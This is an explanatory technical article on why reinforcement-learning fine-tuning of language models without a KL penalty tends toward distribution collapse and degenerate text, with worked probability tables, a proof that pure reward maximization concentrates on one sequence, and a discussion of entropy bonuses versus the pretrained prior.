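# Distribution Collapse and Text Degeneration in Language Models Trained Without a KL Penalty

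## Language models, rewards and the KL penalty

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. Developers first train one to predict the next word across a very large body of human writing. Many then continue with reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule called the reward rates texts the model produces, and training makes the high-scoring texts more likely. This second stage can cause distribution collapse, where the model produces a handful of texts over and over, or text degeneration, where it stops writing readable sentences. The usual protection is a KL penalty, which lowers the training score as the model moves away from its pretrained version, but some developers leave it out.

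### Text as a probability distribution

A language model π assigns a probability π(x) to a sequence x of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. This probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so a three-token text whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01. When the model answers a prompt, these probabilities also depend on the prompt, which the notation omits for brevity.

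A program can generate text from such a distribution in two ways. It can sample, drawing each token at random according to its probability, so that repeated runs give different texts. Or it can search for the single most probable text. An exact search is not feasible, so programs use beam search, which extends a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at each step.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that the most probable text is not the best text for open-ended writing. They gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model of that year, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search produced one plausible clause and then repeated the name of a Mexican university until the text ended. Such loops are self-reinforcing because GPT-2 gives a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs. Plain sampling avoided the loop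 but produced nonsense, which they attributed to the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together come up often. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. A model can therefore be good as a distribution even if its single most probable output is terrible, which matters once training starts to look for a best output.

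### Rewards and policy gradients

The reward r(x) assigns a number to each text x. It can come from an automatic metric, from a second model that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer, or from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. The plain objective is the expected reward, E[r], which is the average reward of texts sampled from π.

Training usually starts from a copy of the pretrained model, π0, and raises E[r] by policy gradient. The simplest version, REINFORCE, samples texts from π and adjusts the model's parameters to make each sampled text more likely in proportion to its reward. In practice, trainers subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward, so texts that score below the baseline become less likely.

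PPO and GRPO, two common refinements, also limit the size of each update. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) describes this limit as keeping the new model close to the old one. The old model is the one from just before the update, not π0, so many small updates can still move π far from π0.

### Entropy and KL divergence

The entropy of a distribution π measures how widely it spreads its probability. It is the average of −ln π(x) over texts x sampled from π, and its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.33 nats, and one that always lands heads has an entropy of zero.

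Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(π, π0) = the sum over all x of π(x)·ln(π(x)/π0(x)).

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. For a coin with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 against a fair coin, it is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. Swapping the two coins changes the result to 0.51 nats.

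The 0.37 is also, up to rounding, the difference between the two entropies, 0.69 and 0.33, because when the second distribution is uniform, the KL divergence equals the maximum possible entropy minus the entropy of the first. An entropy bonus rewards a model for spreading its probability, without reference to π0. It is therefore a KL penalty with a uniform distribution in place of the pretrained model, as Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*.

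### The penalized objective and its optimum

With the penalty, training maximizes

E[r] − β·KL(π, π0).

The weight β, in units of reward per nat, sets how much reward the model must gain for each nat it moves away from π0. At β = 0.1, a change that moves the model five nats further from π0 must raise the reward by at least 0.5 to be worthwhile. In practice, trainers include the penalty in the reward, so each sampled text receives r(x) − β·ln(π(x)/π0(x)). This formula contains both a bonus for text likely under π0 and an entropy bonus. The method is also called KL-control, conservative fine-tuning and KL-regularized RL.

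Among all possible distributions, exactly one maximizes the penalized objective:

π*(x) = π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A toy case with three possible texts shows how it behaves.

| Text | π0 | Reward | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.5 | π* at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.20 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
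| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Lowering β moves probability away from A, the text without reward. B and C have the same reward, and the penalty keeps B twice as likely as C, as it was under π0. At β = 0.1, a model that always produced B would get a reward of 1, but its KL divergence from π0 would be 1.61 nats, giving a penalty of 0.16. The two-to-one mixture of B and C gets the same reward with a divergence of 1.20 nats and a penalty of 0.12. At β = 0 there is no penalty, so the two would score the same.

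Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this optimum using Bayes' rule. The pretrained model is the prior over texts, before any preferences are considered, exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Their derivation assumes that rewards are never positive and sets β = 1, so that exp(r(x)) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability that x is satisfactory. For example, if r(x) is the log of the probability that x is inoffensive, then π* is the pretrained model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Requiring rewards to be non-positive loses no generality when the reward has a maximum, since subtracting a constant from every reward changes only Z.

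This reading is a choice, because exponentiating the reward is a simple way to turn a score into evidence but not the only one. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues call β a parameter "without a clear meaning", and Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that their view helps little in setting it.

The Bayesian reading is most literal when the reward is a plain yes or no. Let b(x) be 1 for acceptable text and 0 for the rest. The target is then

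π0(x)·b(x)/Z,

which is the pretrained model with every unacceptable text removed and the rest scaled up. Z is now the share of π0's samples that pass the test, 0.3 in the toy case. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, define b this way. Korbak, Perez and Buckley borrow the formula for a chatbot that must never swear but print b(x) = 1 for text that contains a curse, which is the wrong way round: their next sentence gives such text a probability of zero. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, his doctoral thesis, repeats the slip.

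Kruszewski and colleagues prove that with a yes/no reward, the posterior approaches this filtered distribution as β shrinks towards zero. The last column of the table is already close to it. At β = 0, however, the objective is plain expected reward, which does not favor the filtered distribution over any other that produces only acceptable text. Kruszewski and colleagues note that some authors set β to zero.

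This describes the optimum, which training may not reach. The penalized objective equals β·ln Z − β·KL(π, π*), so raising it brings π closer to the posterior π*. A run can therefore fail because the posterior is a bad target or because π ends up far from a good one. In the second case, KL(π, π*) grows quickly when π produces text that is very unlikely under the posterior, but much more slowly when π rarely produces some of the text that the posterior allows. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that this asymmetry is why models trained with a KL penalty can still lose variety.

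### Collapse and degeneration

Papers often describe the two kinds of damage together. Korbak, Perez and Buckley, for example, write that collapse appears as "decreased fluency and diversity". But one kind can occur without the other, and an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues found both. They used several methods to train GPT-2 to write text that a classifier would label "very positive", then drew 10,000 samples from each model.

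With the classifier's verdict as the only reward, REINFORCE produced lines such as "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance". All the listed examples are degenerate in this way, but each occurred only once in 10,000 samples. A second run used the product π0(x)·b(x) as the reward, so that a text scored well only if it was both positive and likely under GPT-2. That model collapsed to a single fluent sentence, "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!", which it wrote in all 10,000 samples.

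A third run, which had a yes/no reward and a KL penalty, also collapsed, though not completely. One sentence made up 4,418 of its samples and another made up 3,560. The posterior is very unlikely to look like that, because it keeps the relative odds that GPT-2 gives to equally rewarded texts. GPT-2 itself would have to put nearly half of its positive writing into one sentence. Khalifa and colleagues' method aims at the filtered distribution directly, and its listed samples occurred once each. It is more likely that the penalized run ended up far from its own optimum.

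### Measuring fluency and diversity

The standard measure of fluency is perplexity, the exponential of the average −ln(probability) per token, usually with the probabilities taken from π0. The three-token text with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a perplexity of 4.6, roughly as if the model had chosen among 4.6 equally likely tokens each time. Gibberish has high perplexity, but low perplexity doesn't always mean the text is good, because GPT-2 gives repetitive loops a very high probability. Holtzman and colleagues therefore argue that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, not as low as possible.

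Entropy is the most direct measure of collapse, since a model that always writes the same text has zero entropy. It cannot detect degeneration, because a model that picked every token uniformly at random would have the highest entropy. KL(π, π0), which many experimenters report as a result in its own right, increases with both collapse and degeneration, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. For a model that always produces one text x, the KL from the pretrained model is −ln π0(x) nats, or 20.7 nats if π0 gives x a probability of one in a billion.

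Other measures need only the texts. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and *ReviewAgents* (2025) defines Distinct-n as the number of different n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams. Counted in words, the "performance performance performance" line above scores 5/7, or 0.71, on Distinct-1. The journalism sentence scores 1 because no word in it repeats. Distinct-n is calculated on one text at a time, so it does not fall when a model writes the same good sentence in 10,000 separate outputs.

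Self-BLEU measures how similar generated texts are to each other. It uses BLEU, a score from machine translation for the n-gram overlap between a text and one or more references. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, proposed scoring every generated text against all the others and taking the average, so a higher value means less variety. Self-BLEU catches near-copies that a count of identical outputs misses. In the reward-only runs of Khalifa and colleagues, for example, it was very high although the listed broken sentences were all different, because the models were recombining a small set of words. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, mentions reports that Self-BLEU can fail to detect collapse. Random words would also do well on it, since any kind of difference lowers the score.

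Counting identical outputs is the crudest check and the easiest to interpret. For questions with a definite answer, researchers count distinct answers instead, because differently worded solutions may reach the same result. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports the share of questions for which repeated attempts yield at least two different final answers. For machine-checked mathematical proofs, Kruszewski and colleagues compare the chance that one attempt succeeds with the chance that at least one of 256 does. A model that has narrowed to a few approaches can do well on the single-attempt measure and poorly on the 256-attempt one.

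Whether a loss of variety is a fault depends on the task. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) write in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* that post-training often collapses a model's answers onto one dominant choice. They say this is mostly harmless on benchmarks that accept a single correct answer, but harmful where several answers are valid or the truth is uncertain. Korbak, Perez and Buckley add that the full distribution is useful even for translation and summarization, where one good output might seem enough, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because methods that use many samples often beat the single most probable output.

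## Why maximizing reward alone ends in a single sequence

Without the KL penalty, the training objective is only the expected reward E[r]. In their paper on KL penalties, Korbak and colleagues argue that maximizing it "unavoidably leads to distribution collapse". The mathematical part of this claim is correct and can be proved in a few lines, but it describes where training would end, and real runs stop earlier. Researchers also disagree about whether it is a problem for a model to always give its best answer.

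### The proof

The expected reward is the sum over all x of π(x)·r(x). Let r_max be the highest reward that any text earns. Then

r_max − E[r] = the sum over all x of π(x)·(r_max − r(x)).

No term on the right can be negative, so the shortfall is zero only when π gives zero probability to every text that scores below r_max. If a single text x* has the top score, the only optimal model writes x* every time. If several texts tie for the top score, any division of the probability among them is optimal, including giving it all to one.

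Expected reward, E[r], is linear in the probabilities, so moving probability from a lower-scoring text to a higher-scoring one always raises it. Moving one percentage point from a text that scores 0.99 to one that scores 1.00 raises E[r] by 0.0001, whether the better text already has 1% of the probability or 98%. The possible distributions over three texts form a triangle, and each corner represents a model that writes only one text. A linear function on a triangle is highest at a corner, or along a whole edge if two corners tie for the highest value.

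The proof assumes that a highest reward exists, which is true in practice because a length limit makes the number of possible texts finite. A neural network never assigns exactly zero probability to a text, so a trained model can get close to putting all its probability on one sequence but can't reach that point.

Korbak and colleagues trace the problem to treating a language model as a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions. A policy should pick the best action in each state. A model that writes a whole text without a prompt has only one state and takes only one action, the text itself, so training becomes a search for x*. A generative model should instead reproduce a varied distribution.

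### A worked example

Suppose the pretrained model writes only two texts, each half the time, and the reward gives them 1.00 and 0.99. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal model writes the better text with odds of exp(0.01/β) to one.

| β | Share of the better text | Expected reward | KL from π0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.25% | 0.9950 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.9952 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 0.9973 | 0.11 |
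| 0.001 | 99.995% | 1.0000 | 0.69 |
| 0 (reward alone) | 100% | 1.0000 | 0.69 |

Maximizing reward alone removes all 0.69 nats of the model's entropy to gain 0.005 in reward. The KL penalty prevents this. Moving probability to the better text increases reward at a constant rate of 0.01 per unit, but it increases the penalty at a rate of β times the logarithm of the ratio between the text's current odds and its odds under π0. That rate rises without limit as the other text's probability approaches zero, so at some point moving more probability would increase the penalty by more than the reward. The distribution therefore barely changes when the reward gap is much smaller than β, and puts nearly all its probability on the better text when the gap is much larger.

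An example with only two texts makes the penalty look weaker than it is. Suppose instead that π0 gives the best text a probability of one in a billion, and that every other text scores 0.99. At β = 0.001, the reward multiplies the best text's odds by about 22,000, but its probability is still only about two in 100,000. Its probability rises to about a third at β = 0.0005 and about 99% at β = 0.0004. Lowering β brings the collapse back, but the change can be abrupt, and the β at which it happens depends on how unlikely the best text was under π0.

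### Why better exploration or a better reward would not help

When reinforcement learning ends badly, researchers usually blame poor exploration or a wrong reward. With poor exploration, the model may settle on a mediocre text because it learns only from the texts it samples and never sampled a better one. A wrong reward gives high scores to bad texts.

Korbak and colleagues accept that poor exploration and an imperfect reward make collapse worse, but deny that either causes it. They argue that if training sampled uniformly from all possible texts instead of from the model, it would reliably find x*, and the optimum would still put all the probability on x*. Poor exploration changes which text the model collapses onto. Even if r captured human preferences perfectly and x* really were the best text, the optimum would still be a model that writes only x*, which they say nobody would want. The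 first argument follows from the proof. The second also depends on a judgment about what people want from a language model, and critics reject that judgment.

The proof covers only collapse, not text degeneration. If the reward were perfect, x* would be well written, and a model that repeated it would be fluent. Degeneration also requires that some unreadable text score at least as high as any readable text. This can easily happen when the reward is a classifier or automatic metric developed without such text. So some of the lost fluency in translation, summarization and dialogue that Korbak and colleagues cite as evidence of collapse reflects flawed rewards.

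### One answer per prompt

Most models answer prompts, and for them the result holds for each prompt separately. The objective is the expected reward averaged over prompts, so a model that could treat every prompt independently would maximize it by always giving each prompt its single best answer. Such a model could give 10,000 different answers to 10,000 prompts and still have zero entropy on every one, so the collapse would be visible only in repeated samples from the same prompt. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so habits that raise the reward on some prompts can spread to others.

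Collapse also hides the model's uncertainty, which is a drawback even when one good answer is enough. Suppose a model cannot tell a group of questions apart, and answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for 30%. If the model samples A and B at those rates, it is right 58% of the time, since 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If it always answers A, it is right 70% of the time, so a reward for correctness pushes it to always answer A. Repeated sampling then gives A every time, and a user can no longer see that the answer is doubtful.

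### Why training narrows even among tied texts

A yes/no reward, such as a check on the final answer to a math problem, gives every passing text the same score, so a model that produces many different passing texts is just as optimal as one that always produces the same passing text.

*Entropy-preserving reinforcement learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the update rules of many policy-gradient algorithms reduce entropy during training, which leaves the model less and less able to explore.

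The earlier toy case shows how. Its three texts have pretrained probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10; A fails, and B and C pass. Give the model one adjustable score per text, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, and train it by plain policy gradient. Each time the program samples a passing text, it pushes that text's score up. B comes up twice as often as C, so its score rises twice as fast at first. Equal rises would have kept the odds between them at two to one, and unequal rises widen them, which makes B come up more often still. On average, each score changes in proportion to π(x)·(r(x) − E[r]), and following that average exactly, with no sampling noise, gives these results:

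| Share of outputs that pass | B | C | Odds of B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.14 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.15 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.07 | 14.2 |

Removing the pretrained model's failures would have kept the odds of B to C at 2.0. If this training continued forever, B would end up with all the probability, even though C is equally good. An update that raised each score by r(x) − E[r], regardless of how often the text came up, would also keep the odds at 2.0. A real network does not have a separate score for each text, so these numbers illustrate the tendency but do not predict its size.

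Sampling noise adds to this. Suppose two passing texts are equally likely and a batch contains eight samples of them. The batch splits four to four only 27% of the time. Otherwise, one text gets more reinforcement, and the next batch starts from the shifted odds. The reward does nothing to restore the balance. As one text becomes rare, the program seldom samples it and the shifts get slower, so a model that has drifted to one side tends to stay there for a long time. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* also identifies numerical precision as a practical factor, so even rounding in the computer's arithmetic can matter.

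Both effects depend on the reward varying between samples. Once every sample for a prompt passes, a baseline equal to the average reward cancels each sample's reward, and the updates for that prompt stop. The distribution therefore narrows while the model is still learning to pass, and the model then keeps whatever mixture it has reached.

Texts that earn the same reward can also differ in how reliably the model can produce them. Suppose a text passes when it contains a certain word, and the model has a 50% chance of writing that word at each opportunity. With one opportunity, the model passes half the time, and with four it passes 94% of the time. Training then favors habits that create many opportunities. This may be why a GPT-2 model that Khalifa and colleagues rewarded for mentioning Paris repeated the name, although one mention was enough.

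A KL penalty pulls the policy back toward π0. If the odds of B over C have drifted from 2 under π0 to 14.2, the penalty makes C worth more than B by β·ln(7.1), or about 2β. When β is small, this pull is weak and noise can overwhelm it.

### The double dissociation argument

Korbak and colleagues use the collapse result to argue that the standard method works because it minimizes the divergence between the model and the posterior. The method does this through the KL penalty while also maximizing a reward. They support the claim with a "double dissociation", a neuropsychology term for a pair of cases in which each of two abilities fails while the other remains intact. They say that maximizing reward without minimizing divergence leads to degeneration, while minimizing divergence without reinforcement learning works well.

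Korbak and colleagues use the example of Generative Distributional Control (GDC), which Khalifa and colleagues used to train GPT-2 to match a filtered distribution. GDC minimizes KL(π*, π), where π* is the target and π is the model. This divergence is an average over texts from the target, whereas an expected reward is an average over texts from the model, so GDC is not reinforcement learning (RL) under any choice of reward. Korbak and colleagues report that its results are comparable to those of RL with a KL penalty. Ordinary pretraining minimizes the same kind of divergence, with the distribution of the training texts as the target. Korbak and colleagues think the penalized method can be called RL only because the penalty can be included in the reward. The reward for a text then depends on the model's current probability for it, unlike an ordinary reward.

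*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) directly tests the second half with models of about seven billion parameters. Its supervised method samples a batch of answers to a prompt, for example 16, and picks the one a reward model scores highest. It trains the model on that answer as an ordinary example, with an added KL term that ties the model to its pretrained version, then repeats the cycle with the updated model. The paper compares this method with PPO, also with a KL penalty, in hyperparameter sweeps totalling 100 runs. The loss exploded in 37% of the PPO runs. Only 15.0% of the PPO runs raised the reward, compared with 85.4% of the supervised runs. The supervised method also reached a higher reward than PPO when training started from a model already trained to follow instructions.

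The result supports half of the argument, that a model can learn from a reward model without reinforcement learning. It also shows that a KL penalty does not make PPO reliable, although a better-tuned PPO implementation might have performed much better than the one tested.

Mukobi and colleagues warn in the same paper that training on the selected answers without the KL term can lead to many of the same collapse problems. This complicates the argument, because that version also minimizes a divergence without reinforcement learning, in this case the divergence from the distribution of selected answers. To see why it would collapse, suppose the best answer to a prompt has a probability of 1%. The chance that it appears among 16 samples is 15%, so a model that fitted the selected answers perfectly would give it a probability of 15% after one round, 92% after two and practically 100% after three.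 Mukobi and colleagues take one small training step per round, which slows this shift without changing its direction.

So whether minimizing a divergence protects a model depends on the target. In these examples, the targets that preserve variety are the ones that contain the pretrained model. This conclusion is narrower than that of Korbak and colleagues, and it fits their Bayesian reading better because it attributes the variety to the prior. The reward is still necessary. GDC and *SuperHF* both use a scoring rule to determine which texts the model should favor, and without one, the best way to preserve fluency and variety would be to leave the pretrained model unchanged.

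The first half of the argument, that maximizing reward without the penalty leads to degeneration, holds for the optimum but is too strong as a description of training runs. Lambert, who teaches an online course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, says that developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty to improve learning. He adds that regularization has been returning as models learn to use tools, but now limits drift from the distribution that produced the training samples rather than from the pretrained model. Developers would probably not have dropped the penalty if their models had stopped writing usable text. Their runs may stop far from the optimum, and a loss of variety is easy to overlook on problems with one correct answer. One response to the paper argued that a well-tuned PPO does not need the penalty, because its limit on each update already controls how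 fast the model changes.

In his thesis, Korbak argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback is a special case of distribution matching, the broader family that includes GDC. He also finds that techniques from reinforcement learning, such as the baseline, improve distribution matching by making its gradient estimates less noisy. An RL algorithm can therefore be useful for reaching a target distribution even if that target shouldn't be defined by expected reward.

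### Whether collapse is bad in itself

When Korbak published a version of the argument online, several readers rejected its premise that nobody would want a model to write only its best text. One objected that a model should often have zero entropy, because it should choose whatever output looks best given its beliefs. For example, someone who wants the shortest path through a maze gains nothing from a mixture of the ten shortest. This reader considered staying close to the pretrained distribution something of a hack. If people want ten varied outputs, the reader argued, the reward should include diversity, because it is not clear why staying close to web text would be a good way to get them.

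The objector accepted that randomness helps when a model makes several attempts and cannot remember the earlier ones. Suppose exactly one of two approaches solves a puzzle, and the model is 60% confident in the first. With a single attempt, it should always use the first, which succeeds 60% of the time. With two attempts and no memory, always using the first still gives 60%, but choosing it with probability 0.6 each time gives 76%, the best possible. A model that can see its earlier attempt can try the first approach and then the second, so it always succeeds without randomness. The objector therefore proposes rewarding the model for solving the problem given that its earlier tries failed. A KL penalty would produce the 60/40 mixture only by luck, because its effect depends on the pretrained model's probabilities and on β, and neither has to match the chance that an approach works.

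This remedy is compatible with the proof, which covers only rewards that score each text on its own. Such a reward cannot favor variety, because variety is a property of a set of texts. Once the reward for one attempt depends on the others, the objective is no longer linear in the probabilities. In the puzzle without memory, the chance of success is 0.4 + 1.2p − p², where p is the probability of choosing the first approach, and it is highest at p = 0.6. Both sides therefore add something to the plain objective but disagree about what to add. The objector conceded that putting diversity into the reward is difficult in the short run. It is easier for puzzles, where a checker can tell whether a new attempt succeeded, than for stories or conversation, where someone would have to specify which differences matter.

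Korbak replied that the disagreement is mostly philosophical and depends on what a language model is for. If the model is meant to make decisions in the world, and training on text is only a step toward that, staying close to the original distribution may have only instrumental value. But staying close to the knowledge and rules of inference in human text may be valuable in itself if people will consult the model for knowledge and common-sense reasoning. He also agreed that when a model interacts with its surroundings, maximizing reward tends to produce a single best action for each situation, which is arguably desirable there. Another participant defended the prior for a model meant to predict the world, arguing that feedback with a KL penalty can then select one conditional version of that predictor.

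Korbak also replied that the reward is never perfect. Web text may already be close to what people want, in which case training only has to adjust the model, and the reward model only has to be accurate on text that resembles web text. He added that a Bayesian should not trust a reward model blindly. This defends the KL penalty better than his appeal to the model's purpose, because it also applies to models that make decisions, which can do harm by maximizing a flawed score. But it does not show that collapse would be a fault under a perfect reward. If the reward were perfect and a task called for one answer at a time, the objector would have the stronger argument.

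## What an entropy bonus supplies and what only the prior supplies

If the problem with training on reward alone is lost variety, a developer could reward variety directly, without using the pretrained model. The simplest way is to add an entropy bonus. The KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus, plus a term that depends on the pretrained model, and the two have different effects.

### Splitting the penalty

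The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the KL divergence separates into two sums:

−KL(π, π0) = −Σ π(x)·ln π(x) + Σ π(x)·ln π0(x) = entropy(π) + E[ln π0(x)].

The entropy part rises as π spreads its probability over more texts, whatever those texts are. The log-prior part, E[ln π0(x)], is the average log-probability that the pretrained model assigns to text sampled from π. It falls when π generates text that is unlikely under π0, and variety alone does not affect it.

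Maximizing either entropy or the expected log-prior alone leads to an extreme. Let π0 be a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. A fair coin has the highest entropy, 0.69 nats, and a coin that always lands heads has the highest expected log-prior, −0.11. The sum of the two terms is −0.51 for the fair coin and −0.11 for the always-heads coin. It reaches its maximum of zero only when the coin matches π0, with an entropy of 0.33 and an expected log-prior of −0.33.

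The log-prior part alone is highest when the language model always writes the text that is most probable under π0. Holtzman and colleagues found that, with GPT-2, such text can be a repetitive loop. The log-prior part is therefore a poor guide to good writing unless the entropy part balances it.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 on human judgments and gave three reasons for using a KL penalty. The penalty acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the model in the range where the learned reward is valid. It also helps keep the text coherent and on topic in their tasks of continuing a story in a given style, where they asked people to rate style and relied on the penalty for the rest. An entropy bonus could replace the penalty only for the first purpose, since the other two depend on what text π0 would write.

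### An entropy bonus is a penalty toward random text

If the uniform distribution u replaces π0, the KL penalty reduces to an entropy bonus. The log-prior part is then −ln N for every π, where N is the number of possible strings, and this constant does not change which distribution is best.

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive the optimum for any reference distribution q, which is π*(x) = q(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z. Expanding the definition of KL(π, π*) gives

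KL(π, π*) = KL(π, q) − E[r]/β + ln Z.

Rearranging the penalized objective gives β·ln Z − β·KL(π, π*), as it does when the reference is π0, so the best choice is π = π*. When q = u, the reference is constant and cancels in the normalization, so π* is proportional to exp(r(x)/β).

In the Bayesian reading, a developer who replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus still has a prior, but a flat one, under which every string is equally plausible before the reward is considered. Khalifa and colleagues make the same connection when they describe their method as a generalization of the Maximum Entropy Principle, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes set out in 1957. The principle selects the least specific distribution that satisfies given constraints. This is sensible for someone who knows nothing else about the problem, but a developer with a pretrained language model also has a great deal of information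 about which strings are sentences.

### Four objectives on one example

Suppose a pretrained model can write three ordinary sentences, a repetitive string ("the loop") that gets the highest reward, and 1,000 junk strings. The junk strings have a total prior probability of 0.001, or one in a million each. The table gives the optimum for each of four objectives at β = 1.

| Text | π0 | Reward | Reward alone | Reward + log-prior | Reward + entropy | Reward + KL penalty |
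|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.600 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 27.8% |
| Sentence 2 | 0.300 | 1 | 0% | 100% | 0.3% | 37.7% |
| Sentence 3 | 0.098 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 33.5% |
| Loop | 0.001 | 3 | 100% | 0% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Junk (1,000 strings together) | 0.001 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 97.0% | 0.05% |
| *Average reward* | 0.50 | | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| *Entropy (nats)* | 0.92 | | 0 | 0 | 6.86 | 1.14 |
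| *Average ln π0* | −0.92 | | −6.91 | −1.20 | −13.55 | −1.45 |
| *KL from π0 (nats)* | 0 | | 6.91 | 1.20 | 6.69 | 0.31 |

Reward alone produces the loop every time, so the model is both collapsed and degenerate.

Adding the log-prior to the reward restores fluency but does not prevent collapse. The objective is now the expected value of r(x) + ln π0(x), which is still a fixed score for each text, so the earlier proof applies. Sentence 2 has the highest score, at −0.20 against −0.32 for Sentence 3, so the optimal model writes only Sentence 2. It is also the most probable text in the last column. In Bayesian terms, maximizing this objective finds the peak of the posterior and ignores the rest. The baseline of Khalifa and colleagues that wrote one sentence about journalism 10,000 times did much the same.

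Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, met the problem while training a network to write melodies by rewarding it for following rules of music theory. Their simplest method added the pretrained network's log-probability for each note to the reward. This method learns a score for every possible next note, and its optimal policy always plays the note with the highest score. They called this "not ideal for sequence generation" and got variety back after training by sampling notes in proportion to the exponentials of the scores. Their other methods also subtract the log-probability under the network being trained, which supplies the missing entropy term and makes the optimal policy random.

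With the entropy bonus, 97% of the output is junk. Each junk string has a probability of only 0.097%, the same as Sentence 1, which also has a reward of zero, but there are 1,000 of them. This output is the most varied in the table and also the furthest from text that is likely under π0.

No value of β makes the entropy bonus produce a good model. Lowering β only moves the output from gibberish to collapse. Below about 0.43, the loop becomes more likely than all the junk together, and at 0.3 it has 92% of the probability. At every β, the three sentences together get at most 5.5%.

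Under the KL penalty, the probability of the loop rises about ninefold, but only from about 0.1% to 0.9%. The junk stays negligible because its share depends on its total prior probability, not on the number of strings. The three sentences keep most of the probability, and the better ones gain at the expense of Sentence 1. The protection against the loop depends on β. When β is below about 0.22, the loop becomes more probable than Sentence 3.

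### The real number of junk strings

A thousand junk strings is a very low estimate. In their story tasks, Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-2 write 24 tokens at a time from a vocabulary of 50,257. There are roughly 10^113 such strings, and the uniform distribution over them has an entropy of 24·ln 50,257, or about 260 nats.

There are far fewer readable continuations than junk ones. If a writer had on average three nats of free choice per token (an invented figure, equivalent to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens), there would be about exp(72) readable continuations. Under an entropy bonus with β = 1, readable text would get half the probability only if its reward exceeded that of junk by 260 − 72 = 188.

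A smaller β reduces the required reward gap, but not by enough. For summaries of up to 75 tokens, Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts, with rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1 on the pretrained model's output. On the same assumption, replacing the KL penalty with a bonus on the entropy of whole summaries would require readable summaries to outscore random tokens by about 59 standard deviations for news articles and 18 for Reddit posts. Their reward model was trained on comparisons between texts written by language models, which gave it no examples from which to learn a gap that large.

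A flat prior over strings also favors the longest text allowed. Of all strings of up to 24 tokens, 99.998% have the full 24, because each extra token multiplies the number of possible strings by 50,257. Under π0, by contrast, a text ends where the pretrained model would be likely to end it, and a trained model incurs no KL penalty for extra tokens if it continues as π0 would.

### Entropy per token and entropy per text

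These figures are for the entropy of whole texts, whereas the bonus usually used with PPO is an average of per-token entropies. The program computes the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at each position in a sampled text, then adds the average to the training objective with a small weight.

The entropy of a whole text is the expected sum of the token entropies along it, but the usual entropy bonus does not follow the full gradient of that sum. It adjusts the distribution at each position and treats the text before it as given, so it ignores how each token affects the entropy of later positions. Schulman and colleagues, who call the KL cost a kind of "mental effort", point out that this update counts the immediate effort and leaves out the delayed effort. The correct update for the entropy of whole texts includes the later entropies in the return, the total reward that training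 credits to each choice.

Suppose a text can start with one of two tokens. One leads to a single good text with a reward of 10, the other leads to a million junk texts with a reward of 0 each, and β = 1. Under the whole-text bonus, the good text has a weight of exp(10), about 22,000, against a million for the junk, so it gets 2.2% of the probability. Under the per-token bonus, the probability of each first token depends on the average reward of the texts that follow it, 10 or 0, and not on how many there are, so the good token gets 99.995%.

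So the number of possible strings affects the usual bonus much less, and the figure of 188 does not apply to it, but the size of the vocabulary still matters. If one token is right and 50,256 are wrong, the right one needs an advantage of about 10.8β to get half the probability, which is easier to reach. If exactly one 24-token string had a reward of 20 and every other string had none, the per-token update at β = 1 would converge to a model that writes that string more than 99% of the time. The model that is optimal under whole-text entropy would write it about once in 10^104 attempts.

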